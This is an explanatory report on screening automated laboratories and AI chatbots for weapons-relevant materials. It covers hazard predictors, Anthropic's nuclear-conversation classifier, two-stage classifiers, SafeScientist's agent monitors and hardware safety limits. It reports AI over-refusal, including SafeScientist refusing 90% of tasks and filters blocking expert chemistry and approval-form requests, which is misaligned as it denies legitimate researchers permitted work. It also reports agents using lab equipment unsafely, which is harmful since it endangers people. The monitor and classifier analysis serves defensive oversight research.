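| Purchase of inputs | Substances, amounts and delivery address | The purpose of an order for ordinary ingredients |
| Robot's instructions | Temperatures, pressures, volumes and movements | What the whole sequence is meant to achieve |
| Finished sample | Measured identity and properties | Anything the instruments do not measure |

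The records are more useful together than separately. Suppose a bicycle company asks for a strong, light alloy. The goal is ordinary. The best candidate is strong enough to interest a centrifuge builder, but so are many aircraft alloys. If the company later orders the alloy as tubes far wider than any bicycle frame needs, the owner has good reason to ask why, which neither the alloy nor the customer's identity would have provided on its own.

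Checking users is easier for a laboratory than for a chatbot provider. A laboratory with a few hundred customers would have time to check each one before opening an account, which Anthropic could not do for its users when the June 2026 order arrived. The laboratory could also limit new customers to routine materials and let vetted customers do more, much as Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to Mythos 5.

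Purchases are most informative for materials that have few uses. For nuclear material, a list of uranium, thorium and plutonium is enough. A supplier's invoice for ordinary ingredients shows little, because a busy laboratory buys them in bulk for many projects. The laboratory's own stock records are better evidence because they show which materials each customer's experiment used.

### Matching lists and predicting hazards

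The simplest way to screen a candidate or a plan is to compare it with a list. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of ChemCrow, an AI chemistry agent that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors before planning an experiment. ChemCrow also warns about or blocks syntheses that it predicts will yield an energetic material.

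Hazard prediction is meant to catch new substances that a list of names misses. It uses a candidate's structure to estimate how the candidate will behave, or how closely it resembles known dangerous substances. For biology, Tomašev and colleagues propose mandatory checks before an experiment runs. These would combine matching against known sequences with predictions of structure and function.

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, used past US decisions to place compounds under legal control to measure how well prediction works on substances that regulators had not yet listed. For each decision, the screen could use only compounds that were already regulated on that date, as a real screen would have had to. It compared the new compound's structure and basic physical properties with those of the older ones. Shao and colleagues set the screen to raise false alarms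 on about 5% of ordinary compounds.

The screen caught 90 of the 107 compounds it could score, or 84%. It caught 57 of the 58 that had the same core ring structure as a compound already regulated, but only 33 of the 49 with a new core, or 67%. It could not score another 25 because they came so early in the record that there were too few older compounds to compare them with.

Shao and colleagues then added predictions of how each compound would act on 12 targets in the human body, and the total fell from 90 to 89. The extra predictions did not help because they also raised the scores of harmless compounds, so the threshold for an alarm had to rise too. This result gives reason to doubt that adding more models will fix a screen's weakness on new chemistry.

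A design loop is meant to find new things, so the 67% figure is probably more relevant to an ambitious one. Today's automated laboratories mostly work close to known chemistry, where the screen did much better. But drugs and other psychoactive substances made up 88.5% of the collection of compounds used for the study, so the study provides little evidence about explosives and none about alloys.

Prediction should work differently for explosives and strong alloys. An explosive's power depends fairly directly on its composition and density, and control lists already set performance limits that a screen could use. A strong alloy has no dangerous structure to recognise. Its sensitivity depends on the part someone intends to make from it, which a screen can't determine from the alloy alone.

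### What the user wants to do with it

The same compound can appear in a request for a recipe and in a request for an antidote. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to sort requests into four kinds: describing a substance, protecting people from it, making or changing it, and obtaining it. Their system allows the first two kinds even when the compound is dangerous. For the other two, it blocks the request if it flags the compound and holds the request for human review if the evidence is incomplete.

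Shao and colleagues tested the combined system on 82 compounds that the United States had controlled since 2016 and 410 comparison compounds. It blocked 94% of requests to make or obtain the controlled compounds and held the rest for review. Much of this success came from matching compounds to an official register, which contributed to the alarm for 59 of the 82. The researchers had examined the wording of the test requests while developing the system, and they used simulated laboratory tools, so results in a real laboratory would probably be worse.

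The system also blocked or held 25% of requests to make or obtain the comparison compounds. The hazard screen flagged only 17 of the 410 compounds. Another 86 went to review because the system could not confirm their identity or source, so better records would prevent more of these delays than a better hazard model would.

### The nuclear-conversation classifier

The government's criteria for nuclear secrets are partly classified, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to develop its screen for nuclear conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the aim as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets.

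According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing its Claude models in a secure environment. The NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. To test the classifier without reading users' conversations or revealing secrets, Anthropic generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

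The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the roughly 300 prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts in general. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so that rate would produce many false alarms.

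When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as talk about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This shows that the classifier was working, but because the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, it gives little indication of how often the classifier would miss a careful user. Anthropic did not publish error rates for real conversations.

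This approach would only partly work for a design loop. A classifier of this kind needs language to analyze, but the goal given to a self-driving laboratory may be a table of target properties with no explanation. A laboratory could require customers to explain their purpose in writing, so that a classifier could examine the explanation and a reviewer could compare it with later orders.

### Checks on AI research agents

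An AI agent that plans the work may turn a harmless request into a risky experiment, so the owner needs to check what the agent does as well as what the user asks for. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an AI research system with checks at four points. These cover the user's request, the discussion among the AI agents that develop the idea, the agents' use of laboratory tools, and the paper they write.

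Zhu and colleagues report that SafeScientist improved safety by 35% over earlier research agents. The figure comes from 20 risky biology tasks, on which another AI model, GPT-4o, scored the safety of each result out of 5. Two earlier systems averaged 2.45, and SafeScientist averaged 3.30 with its check on requests switched off. None of the 20 tasks included an experiment.

With that check on, the average rose to 4.83, but the system refused 90% of the tasks, and each refusal automatically scored 5. The two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, no better than before, so all the extra safety came from refusals. Many of those refusals may have been right, since Zhu and colleagues chose the tasks for their risks, but the test didn't measure how much ordinary research the check would also have refused.

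The test of laboratory tools is more relevant here. It used 120 scenarios with simulated equipment and counted how often the agent followed the rules for safe operation.

| Instructions given to the agent | Safe tool use without the monitor | Safe tool use with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Malicious | 5.8% | 47.5% |

The monitor had a large effect, removing nearly all of the difference in safety between harmless and malicious instructions. But the agent still used the equipment unsafely about half the time, even when nobody was trying to misuse it. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and current models would probably do better. The rules concerned hazards such as dangerous settings, so an agent could follow all of them and still make a material that nobody should have.

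### Fixed limits in the equipment

*Safe-SDL* starts from the assumption that the AI will sometimes make mistakes, and puts the limits in separate software and hardware that the AI does not control. The owner first defines the permitted conditions, such as the highest temperature and pressure, the ingredients the laboratory may use and the space in which a robot arm may move. The system then handles each request in stages:

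1. It records the request and reserves the equipment.
2. It simulates the whole operation, including the conditions between the start and the finish.
3. It compares the simulation with the permitted conditions and rejects the request if any limit would be crossed.
4. If the request passes, the robots carry it out while sensors watch for differences from the simulation.
5. It confirms that the result matches the plan, and keeps a signed record of every stage.

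A final controller adjusts commands while the equipment is running. It uses a safety margin, written *h*, which is positive inside the permitted range and zero at its edge. The closer the equipment gets to the edge, the more slowly the controller lets it approach. Suppose a furnace has a limit of 200°C, so that *h* is 200 minus the current temperature, and the owner allows the margin to shrink by at most a tenth of its current value each minute. At 180°C the furnace may heat by 2°C a minute, at 190°C by 1°C, and at 200°C not at all. If the AI requests 5°C a minute at 180°C, the controller allows 2°C, the safe rate closest to the request.

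These limits are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but they also help against misuse when a weapons-relevant material needs conditions or ingredients that the laboratory does not permit. Unlike a control list, an allow-list of ingredients blocks everything that nobody has approved. A laboratory that only makes battery materials could use a short allow-list without restricting its work much. One that explores widely would need a long list, which would give much less protection.

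*Safe-SDL* illustrates the design with a case in which the AI plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts dangerous overheating, the system rejects the command, and the AI changes its plan to add the catalyst over 30 minutes. The example shows how the parts should work together but does not measure how often they would succeed. The paper leaves results from deployments to later versions. The complete design therefore remains a proposal, although some existing laboratory systems use parts of it.

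### Human approval

*Safe-SDL* also proposes levels of human control. At the strictest automated level, a person approves every step. At higher levels, people approve plans, watch the work or review it periodically. A laboratory would move up a level after a record of safe operation, typically hundreds of successful runs, and move down automatically after an incident. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent's freedom should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of its proposed actions.

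After 300 runs without an accident, an automated laboratory's owner can be about 95% confident that the true accident rate is below 1%. The same record is poor evidence about misuse, because perhaps none of the customers who ordered those runs wanted anything dangerous. A laboratory's safety record should therefore not be a reason to stop checking what people ask it to make.

Human reviewers can use context that no current screen has, such as knowing that a customer's explanation makes no sense for its industry. *MADDIE* (2026), which describes an AI system for designing drugs, recommends comparing structures with known toxic molecules and involving medicinal chemists in laboratory testing before connecting the system to a fully automatic laboratory. But *Safe-SDL* warns that human approval could become a formality as laboratories get faster. Reviewers need to see the few facts that matter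 and have enough time to think about them.

### The finished sample

Testing the finished sample is the last chance to stop a material before it leaves the building, and the only check that uses the material's actual properties. By then a small amount already exists, but the owner can still refuse to ship it or make more.

How well an automated design loop can screen what it makes depends on its instruments. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by mass, initially failed to tell them apart. The system treated the synthesis as successful, went on to the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. To solve the problem, the laboratory added a second kind of measurement that depends on structure instead of mass. Ferreira da Silva and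 colleagues similarly recommend checking important actions against measurements that the AI agent does not control.

### Ten dangerous candidates in a million

Screening is hardest when dangerous candidates are very rare. Suppose a design program proposes one million materials, ten of them dangerous, and a screen catches 95% of those ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 dangerous materials and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,050 flagged materials is dangerous.

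If a specialist needs ten minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 210 working days. The specialist would see a real one roughly once a month. Few people would stay alert under those conditions, so the reviewer would probably miss some of the dangerous candidates that the screen caught.

A screen that catches 95% and wrongly flags only 1% would also be better than the one in Shao and colleagues' historical test, which wrongly flagged between 4.4% and 5.4% of ordinary compounds, depending on the date. At a 5% rate, screening a million candidates would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

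Screening takes far less work if the owner checks the samples a laboratory is about to make rather than every material the design program proposes. A design program may propose a million materials, but the A-Lab's 2025 campaign made only 352 samples. A screen with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag three or four of those. Even without a screen, at about seven samples a day, a specialist could review each day's plans in a little over an hour. For laboratories of this size, the work of checking is therefore a weak reason not to do it.

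If screening happens only when someone wants to make a material, the design program has already produced the full list of candidates, which may itself be sensitive. A company that sells designs and never makes anything has no later stage at which to screen, so the calculation for a million candidates applies to it.

### How a second check changes the burden

A follow-up check on the flagged candidates can remove most false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI systems that test computer security, calculates the effect from the odds that a flagged item is dangerous. Each independent check multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of dangerous items it flags divided by the share of harmless items it flags.

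In the example, the odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The screen's likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95, which raises the odds to about 1 to 1,050. If the follow-up check is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the screen's, it multiplies the odds by 95 again, to about 1 to 11. About 1 in 12 of the remaining alarms is then real.

The improvement depends on the follow-up check's errors being independent of the screen's. The check may repeat the screen's mistakes, for example because both learned from the same data. The table shows what happens to the same million candidates.

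| Arrangement | Dangerous candidates caught, out of 10 | False alarms left for people |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Independent follow-up check | 9.0 | 100 |
| Follow-up check that repeats half of the screen's false alarms | 9.0 | 5,050 |
| Follow-up check identical to the screen | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Looser screen (catches 99%, flags 10%) with an independent follow-up check | 9.4 | 1,000 |

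An independent follow-up check cuts the specialist's work from 210 days to a little over two. But the two checks together miss one dangerous candidate in ten instead of one in twenty, because a candidate counts as dangerous only if both flag it. The looser screen in the last row avoids most of these extra misses but requires about 20 days of review.

Checking a request twice with the same AI model but different instructions gains very little. *Agentic Security* describes this as "one detector with extra latency". In a design loop, a comparison of structures followed by a physical simulation should be more independent than two language models that read the same description. In a small real example, Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised false alarms about the Middle East, and the tool that cleared them had information the classifier lacked, because it considered several conversations together.

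Companies already use this arrangement for chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a first classifier examined every conversation and sent about 10% to a second, which used three times as much compute. Because a flag from the first classifier led only to a closer look, Cunningham and colleagues could set it to flag generously. Their final version flagged 0.05% of real conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

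### Legitimate research that a screen stops

A filter can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse specialists often. When *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the earlier system on chemistry questions, the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of those from a general exam but 26% of those from a much harder, expert-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, and the newer system may do much better, but its 0.05% overall rate doesn't prove that. If expert chemistry questions made up one conversation in 500, a filter could block a quarter of those conversations and no others, and its overall rate would still be 0.05%.

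The people most affected would be those whose work most resembles weapons work, such as researchers who study antidotes, safer explosives for mining or reactor fuel. A government may most want to help these same people. Screens can even obstruct safety paperwork. Shao and colleagues' system allowed 98% of requests for descriptions or protective advice, but for 47% of the compounds it blocked or held requests to explain an approval form for obtaining a sample. The word for obtaining something was apparently enough to cause these errors.

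Delays matter less in a laboratory than in a chatbot conversation, where users expect answers in seconds. A furnace run can take most of a day and often has to wait for equipment anyway, so an owner who reviews plans while they are in the queue might cause almost no delay. If the owner refuses a project outright, the researcher needs a way to appeal, ideally to someone who understands the chemistry.

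### A good hazard predictor is itself sensitive

A model that predicts which materials are dangerous can help a laboratory avoid them or help someone else find them. Urbina and colleagues' drug-design experiment showed this for toxicity. The same problem would arise with explosives, because a program that predicts detonation performance well enough to apply the limits in a control list is also useful to someone who wants a more powerful explosive.

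Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the predictor on their own computers and telling customers only whether a design has passed, failed or gone to review. Customers could learn much more about how the predictor works from exact scores. Developers can also limit who may use it and record each user's requests. Shao and colleagues left out the most sensitive material and restricted access to their data and code. They review each researcher's application individually.

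This secrecy makes a screen harder to trust, because outside researchers can't easily confirm that it catches what its developer claims or find out why it keeps rejecting a harmless class of materials. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons, where some of the criteria are classified. Restricting a predictor also achieves less when similar ones are already public, as they are for many kinds of toxicity. The case for secrecy is strongest when a predictor works well on materials nobody has made yet. For those materials, the published evidence for screening is also weakest and outside testing would be most useful.

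## Who could require such screening and check that it is done?

US safety rules for biology laboratories mostly depend on which organisms a laboratory knowingly handles. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) found that these rules don't account for what an automated laboratory could make if somebody misused or took control of it. Laws on explosives, toxic chemicals and nuclear material similarly regulate the material itself, and generally leave the owner of a robotic laboratory to decide whether to screen customers' designs.

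Governments have the power to require screening, but they see little of this work. The organisations that see most of it have little power over anyone except their own customers.

| Body | What it can see | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its hosted models and the plans they write, but nothing from downloaded copies of open-weight models | Its own users, by refusing requests or closing accounts |
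| Laboratory operator | The customer, the plan, the robots' instructions and the test results | Its own customers, by contract |
| Equipment maker | The buyer, and later use only if the machine reports back | Buyers, through conditions of sale and locks built into the machine |
| Supplier of ingredients or DNA | The order and the delivery address | Its own customers, by refusing to sell |
| National regulator | Whatever the law makes firms report or show to inspectors | Firms in its jurisdiction, through licences, inspections and penalties |
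| Supplier group, such as the Australia Group | What member governments choose to share | Nobody; each member decides what to write into its own law |

A government can also act through the research it funds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that funders make their support conditional on a security review, but predicts that enforcement would be uneven. The US government chose a version of this approach for synthetic DNA, the closest precedent for automated laboratories.

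### What DNA companies must do, and what they choose to do

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence a customer requests with known sequences of concern and check who the customer is, to avoid supplying part of a dangerous virus. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to doing both. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that more than 30 leading providers had committed to voluntary screening, but argued that voluntary standards were no replacement for federal guidance.

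On 5 November 2026 the US government made part of this practice compulsory. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in the Chinese science press, that federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should apply in full by about October 2027.

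The policy is a condition of federal funding, so it does not bind every DNA company. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a workable system and says Congress can close the gap. A U.S. Senate bill to do so, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, went to committee in January.

The US advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in January that the European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill and that the UK government would consider making it mandatory. China has no mandatory national system, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, although two large providers with links to China, BGI Bio-Solutions and GenScript, belong to the voluntary consortium.

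| Measure | Latest reported status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's commitments | Voluntary | Members only |
| US policy of November 2026 | Being phased in | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers they buy from |
| US Senate bill | In committee | Would cover all providers that sell to US customers |
| EU biotechnology bill | Proposed | Nobody yet |
| UK rules | Under consideration | Nobody yet |
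| National rules in China | None | Nobody |

Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, told reporters that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. But Wang reports that the government gave the job of enforcing the policy to its standards agency, NIST, without enough money to do it. Endy said that NIST had a lot to do in a very short time and that the funding was uncertain. Kevin Esvelt of MIT found some of the key wording vague and hoped that companies would extend the checks to all their customers. They might well do so, since it would be awkward to run one system for federally funded customers and another for everyone else.

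### A consortium of cloud laboratories

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed a Cloud Laboratory Security Consortium modelled on the one for DNA. According to Smith and colleagues, its members would share screening methods, agree on standards for checking customers and exchange data. Without this exchange, a customer whom one laboratory turns away can apply to another. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other about refused exports for much the same reason. The consortium's members would also need rules on confidentiality, because a drug company's orders reveal what it is working on.

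A consortium would be fairly easy to assemble because there are few potential members. RAND's 2025 survey found 15 cloud laboratory organisations in five countries. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that exaggerating the number could alienate people whose help is needed for biosecurity.

Smith and colleagues propose matching the checks on customers to what a laboratory could make if an attacker took full control of it. Laboratories that cannot work with living things or DNA would need no extra checks. Those that can would carry out basic checks, such as confirming a university email address, and those that could also make a disease-causing organism would compare customers with watchlists and investigate them more thoroughly. The riskiest laboratories would also trace payments, find out who ultimately owns a customer's company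 and warn each other about suspicious orders.

This scheme covers only biology, so it would put the A-Lab and most of the other laboratories described earlier in the group that needs no extra checks. The US government's definition of a cloud laboratory, adopted under President Biden, also refers only to the life sciences. A scheme for materials would have to be based on whether a laboratory's equipment could make a listed explosive, a toxic chemical or a controlled alloy, and in what quantity.

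The DNA precedent is also less helpful for screening the work itself. Many dangerous sequences are distinctive, but experts told Smith and colleagues that most intermediate steps in making a virus look like ordinary laboratory work. Mixing and heating powders is at least as ordinary. A cloud laboratory would therefore have to rely more on knowing its customers than a DNA company does.

Brockmann and colleagues doubt how well that would work. New users of a cloud laboratory generally provide personal details, an affiliation and payment information, but it is unclear how much of this the laboratory could verify. Brockmann and colleagues expect such checks to hinder a non-state group more than a state or a state-backed group. DNA companies have similar trouble identifying the final user when an order passes through other firms, as *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic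 acid synthesis* notes. The paper suggests adding stronger identity checks to the digital identifiers that researchers already use, so that each supplier does not have to verify customers from scratch.

### How an outsider could check

A laboratory can have a written screening policy without following it. An auditor can inspect the records, but a more direct test is to place suspicious orders without warning and see whether the laboratory stops them. The Senate bill on DNA would use both audits and adversarial tests of this kind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

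If a laboratory misses one suspicious order in ten, five independent test orders have a 41% chance of revealing the weakness, while 20 have an 88% chance. One test a year would therefore show very little about a laboratory that catches most suspicious orders.

Smith and colleagues would start with voluntary self-assessment and use outside checks for laboratories that could make dangerous organisms. They would add legal requirements only if voluntary action failed or the technology advanced sharply. This order is reasonable if their assessment of current risk is right. They interviewed 21 people, five of whom worked at automated laboratories, and most of the operators and biosecurity experts thought that current facilities could not make a dangerous virus without extensive work by staff on site. But nobody has tested this formally, and laboratories that assess themselves have an interest in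 finding that their risks are low.

Good records would help investigators as well as auditors. Smith and colleagues suggest keeping equipment logs that nobody could overwrite, even by taking over the control software. Brockmann and colleagues say that a laboratory's records could be evidence of an illegal export, but note that many countries also require proof of intent, which is harder to find when software did most of the work. They recommend that governments tell laboratories directly about their obligations, partly so that a laboratory could not later claim ignorance.

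### Tests that need secret criteria

A laboratory can build its screen for many sensitive materials from public information, since governments publish the limits for explosives, alloys and fibres, but some of the criteria for nuclear weapons design are classified. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that this may be one reason AI companies have discussed nuclear risks less than biological ones.

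One solution is for officials with security clearances to do the testing. Anthropic's classifier for nuclear-related conversations came from such an arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, leads a task force called TRAINS, in which specialists from several agencies test models for national-security risks. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI use the task force to evaluate AI tools for biological design as well.

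Government-run testing works best for a few large developers. Officials can spend a year with one company, but not with every start-up that trains a model to design materials. They could offer smaller firms a simpler service that marks a set of answers as acceptable or not. This service would also need limits, because someone who submitted enough answers could begin to work out the secret criteria from the marks.

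Case Lackner and Kara, whose paper grew out of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 workshops, recommend starting with theft and sabotage, which AI developers and nuclear security experts can discuss without weapons secrets. But this leaves open whether a model could help a state that already has nuclear material, the question that most needs classified knowledge.

### Foreign experts and export rules

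Export law can limit who takes part in a test even when the criteria are not classified. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares test prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. Under the deemed-export rule, that counts as an export to Canada.

In this example, the American may not need a licence. The Commerce Department lets companies share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without one. The State Department's rules on military information are much stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude information about biological agents, so a company needs permission to share that information with almost any foreign expert. Getting permission can take a month or more, while AI companies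 often want to finish their tests within weeks.

Both departments can grant permission for several years at a time, so a large company that plans ahead can avoid much of the delay. Planning ahead helps less when testers find an unexpected problem and need a particular specialist quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission for AI companies to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

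Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exemption for approved organisations. It could cover only experts from low-risk countries and require staff screening, regular audits and records that the government could review. They also want officials to confirm that testing a model does not count as assisting a weapons programme. An exemption from the Commerce and State Departments would not give foreign experts access to secret nuclear weapons data, because a separate law protects it.

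Export law also gives companies a reason to test their models, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. If a model gives controlled information to foreign users, the developer may be responsible. The aim should therefore be to make testing easier without removing that responsibility.

### What the initiatives of 2026 cover

On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The conference's organisers then adopted seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Under the third, nuclear and biological research should become "more proliferation-resistant", which could include screening in automated laboratories. Under the fourth, developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger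 oversight as risks grow.

The Asilomar Principles do not mention automated laboratories, and they do not cover explosives or chemical weapons. They are also not binding, since no government or company had to sign them. Their practical value may depend on a proposal in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) for a permanent forum where AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Such a forum could consider automated laboratories if it invited the people who run them.

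The Australia Group has come closer to the subject. Brockmann and colleagues presented their work on cloud laboratories to its members in 2025. At the June 2026 plenary, members discussed AI, new ways of producing chemicals and controls on intangible transfers. But the chair's public statement records only that members noted AI's benefits and risks, and it includes no measure on automated laboratories. As a modest first step, the group could publish guidance on how companies should organise their export compliance, which would not require changing its lists. As of May 2025 it had not done so, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU all had. The Wassenaar Arrangement updated its guidance in 2025.

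Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
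- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

As Transformer describes them, the proposals regulate AI models and their developers, not the laboratories that use the models. They could still affect an automated laboratory indirectly. If a regulator required a model to refuse certain requests, it would also refuse them when a laboratory made them, but a laboratory that used an older open-weight model might not be affected. None of the three proposals is law, and a new Congress takes office in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

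### Cost and unequal access

Screening costs small laboratories more per customer. In a hypothetical example, a compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year adds $7,500 per customer at a laboratory with 20 customers, but only $75 at one with 2,000. Brockmann and colleagues note that start-ups often have small staffs and may have no compliance systems.

Smith and colleagues reply that many DNA companies adopted voluntary screening without harming their growth or profits. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the companies that volunteered may have been the ones that could best afford it. A consortium would let small laboratories share the cost of tools and background checks. Governments could also require less of laboratories that make only a narrow range of harmless materials.

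Screening could also unfairly exclude researchers in developing countries. A check that looks for a well-known university or a long record of publications will pass a professor in Boston more easily than an equally honest one at a new institute in Malawi. Rejecting the professor in Malawi adds no security and denies them equipment that may not exist nearby. The Asilomar Principles call for AI governance that doesn't deepen such divides, and *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* favours matching access to risk over blanket restrictions. A laboratory could, for example, let a new customer order routine work immediately but check their identity before accepting anything more sensitive.

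Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest another way to widen access, by giving small, portable laboratory modules to institutions with few resources. These institutions would depend less on foreign companies, but the equipment would be spread across more places. Smith and colleagues think a few monitored facilities would be easier to oversee than many scattered ones. Governments may therefore have to choose between wider ownership and easier supervision, unless the modules have built-in screening that somebody maintains.

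### Work that moves abroad or into private laboratories

If one country requires screening, some customers may go to laboratories in countries that don't. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised this concern about the US policy on DNA screening, which applies only within the United States. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt US standards to keep selling to American customers. The same incentive could work for cloud laboratories, particularly if the few countries that have them acted together, but a laboratory that didn't need American customers would have little reason to comply.

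Moving the work abroad also creates a risk for someone trying to avoid attention, because a sample from a foreign laboratory has to cross a border, where export licensing officers or customs inspectors may stop it. This protection is much weaker if the customer needs only data.

Screening is harder to require and check on privately owned equipment. A benchtop DNA machine makes one kind of product, so its manufacturer can build screening into it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends on-device screening that users cannot tamper with, along with secure authorisation and audits. However, Gronvall notes that the US policy applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to.

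The maker of a furnace or robot arm has much less to screen, because the machine has no data on what material it is handling or why. Someone who assembles a laboratory from such parts controls the software and can leave out any screening. A rule for cloud laboratories would not cover them, though they would still have to obtain ingredients, comply with domestic licensing laws and find people who can keep the robots working. Screening at cloud laboratories would therefore do most to stop people who lack the skill or equipment to build their own, and much less to stop a state.
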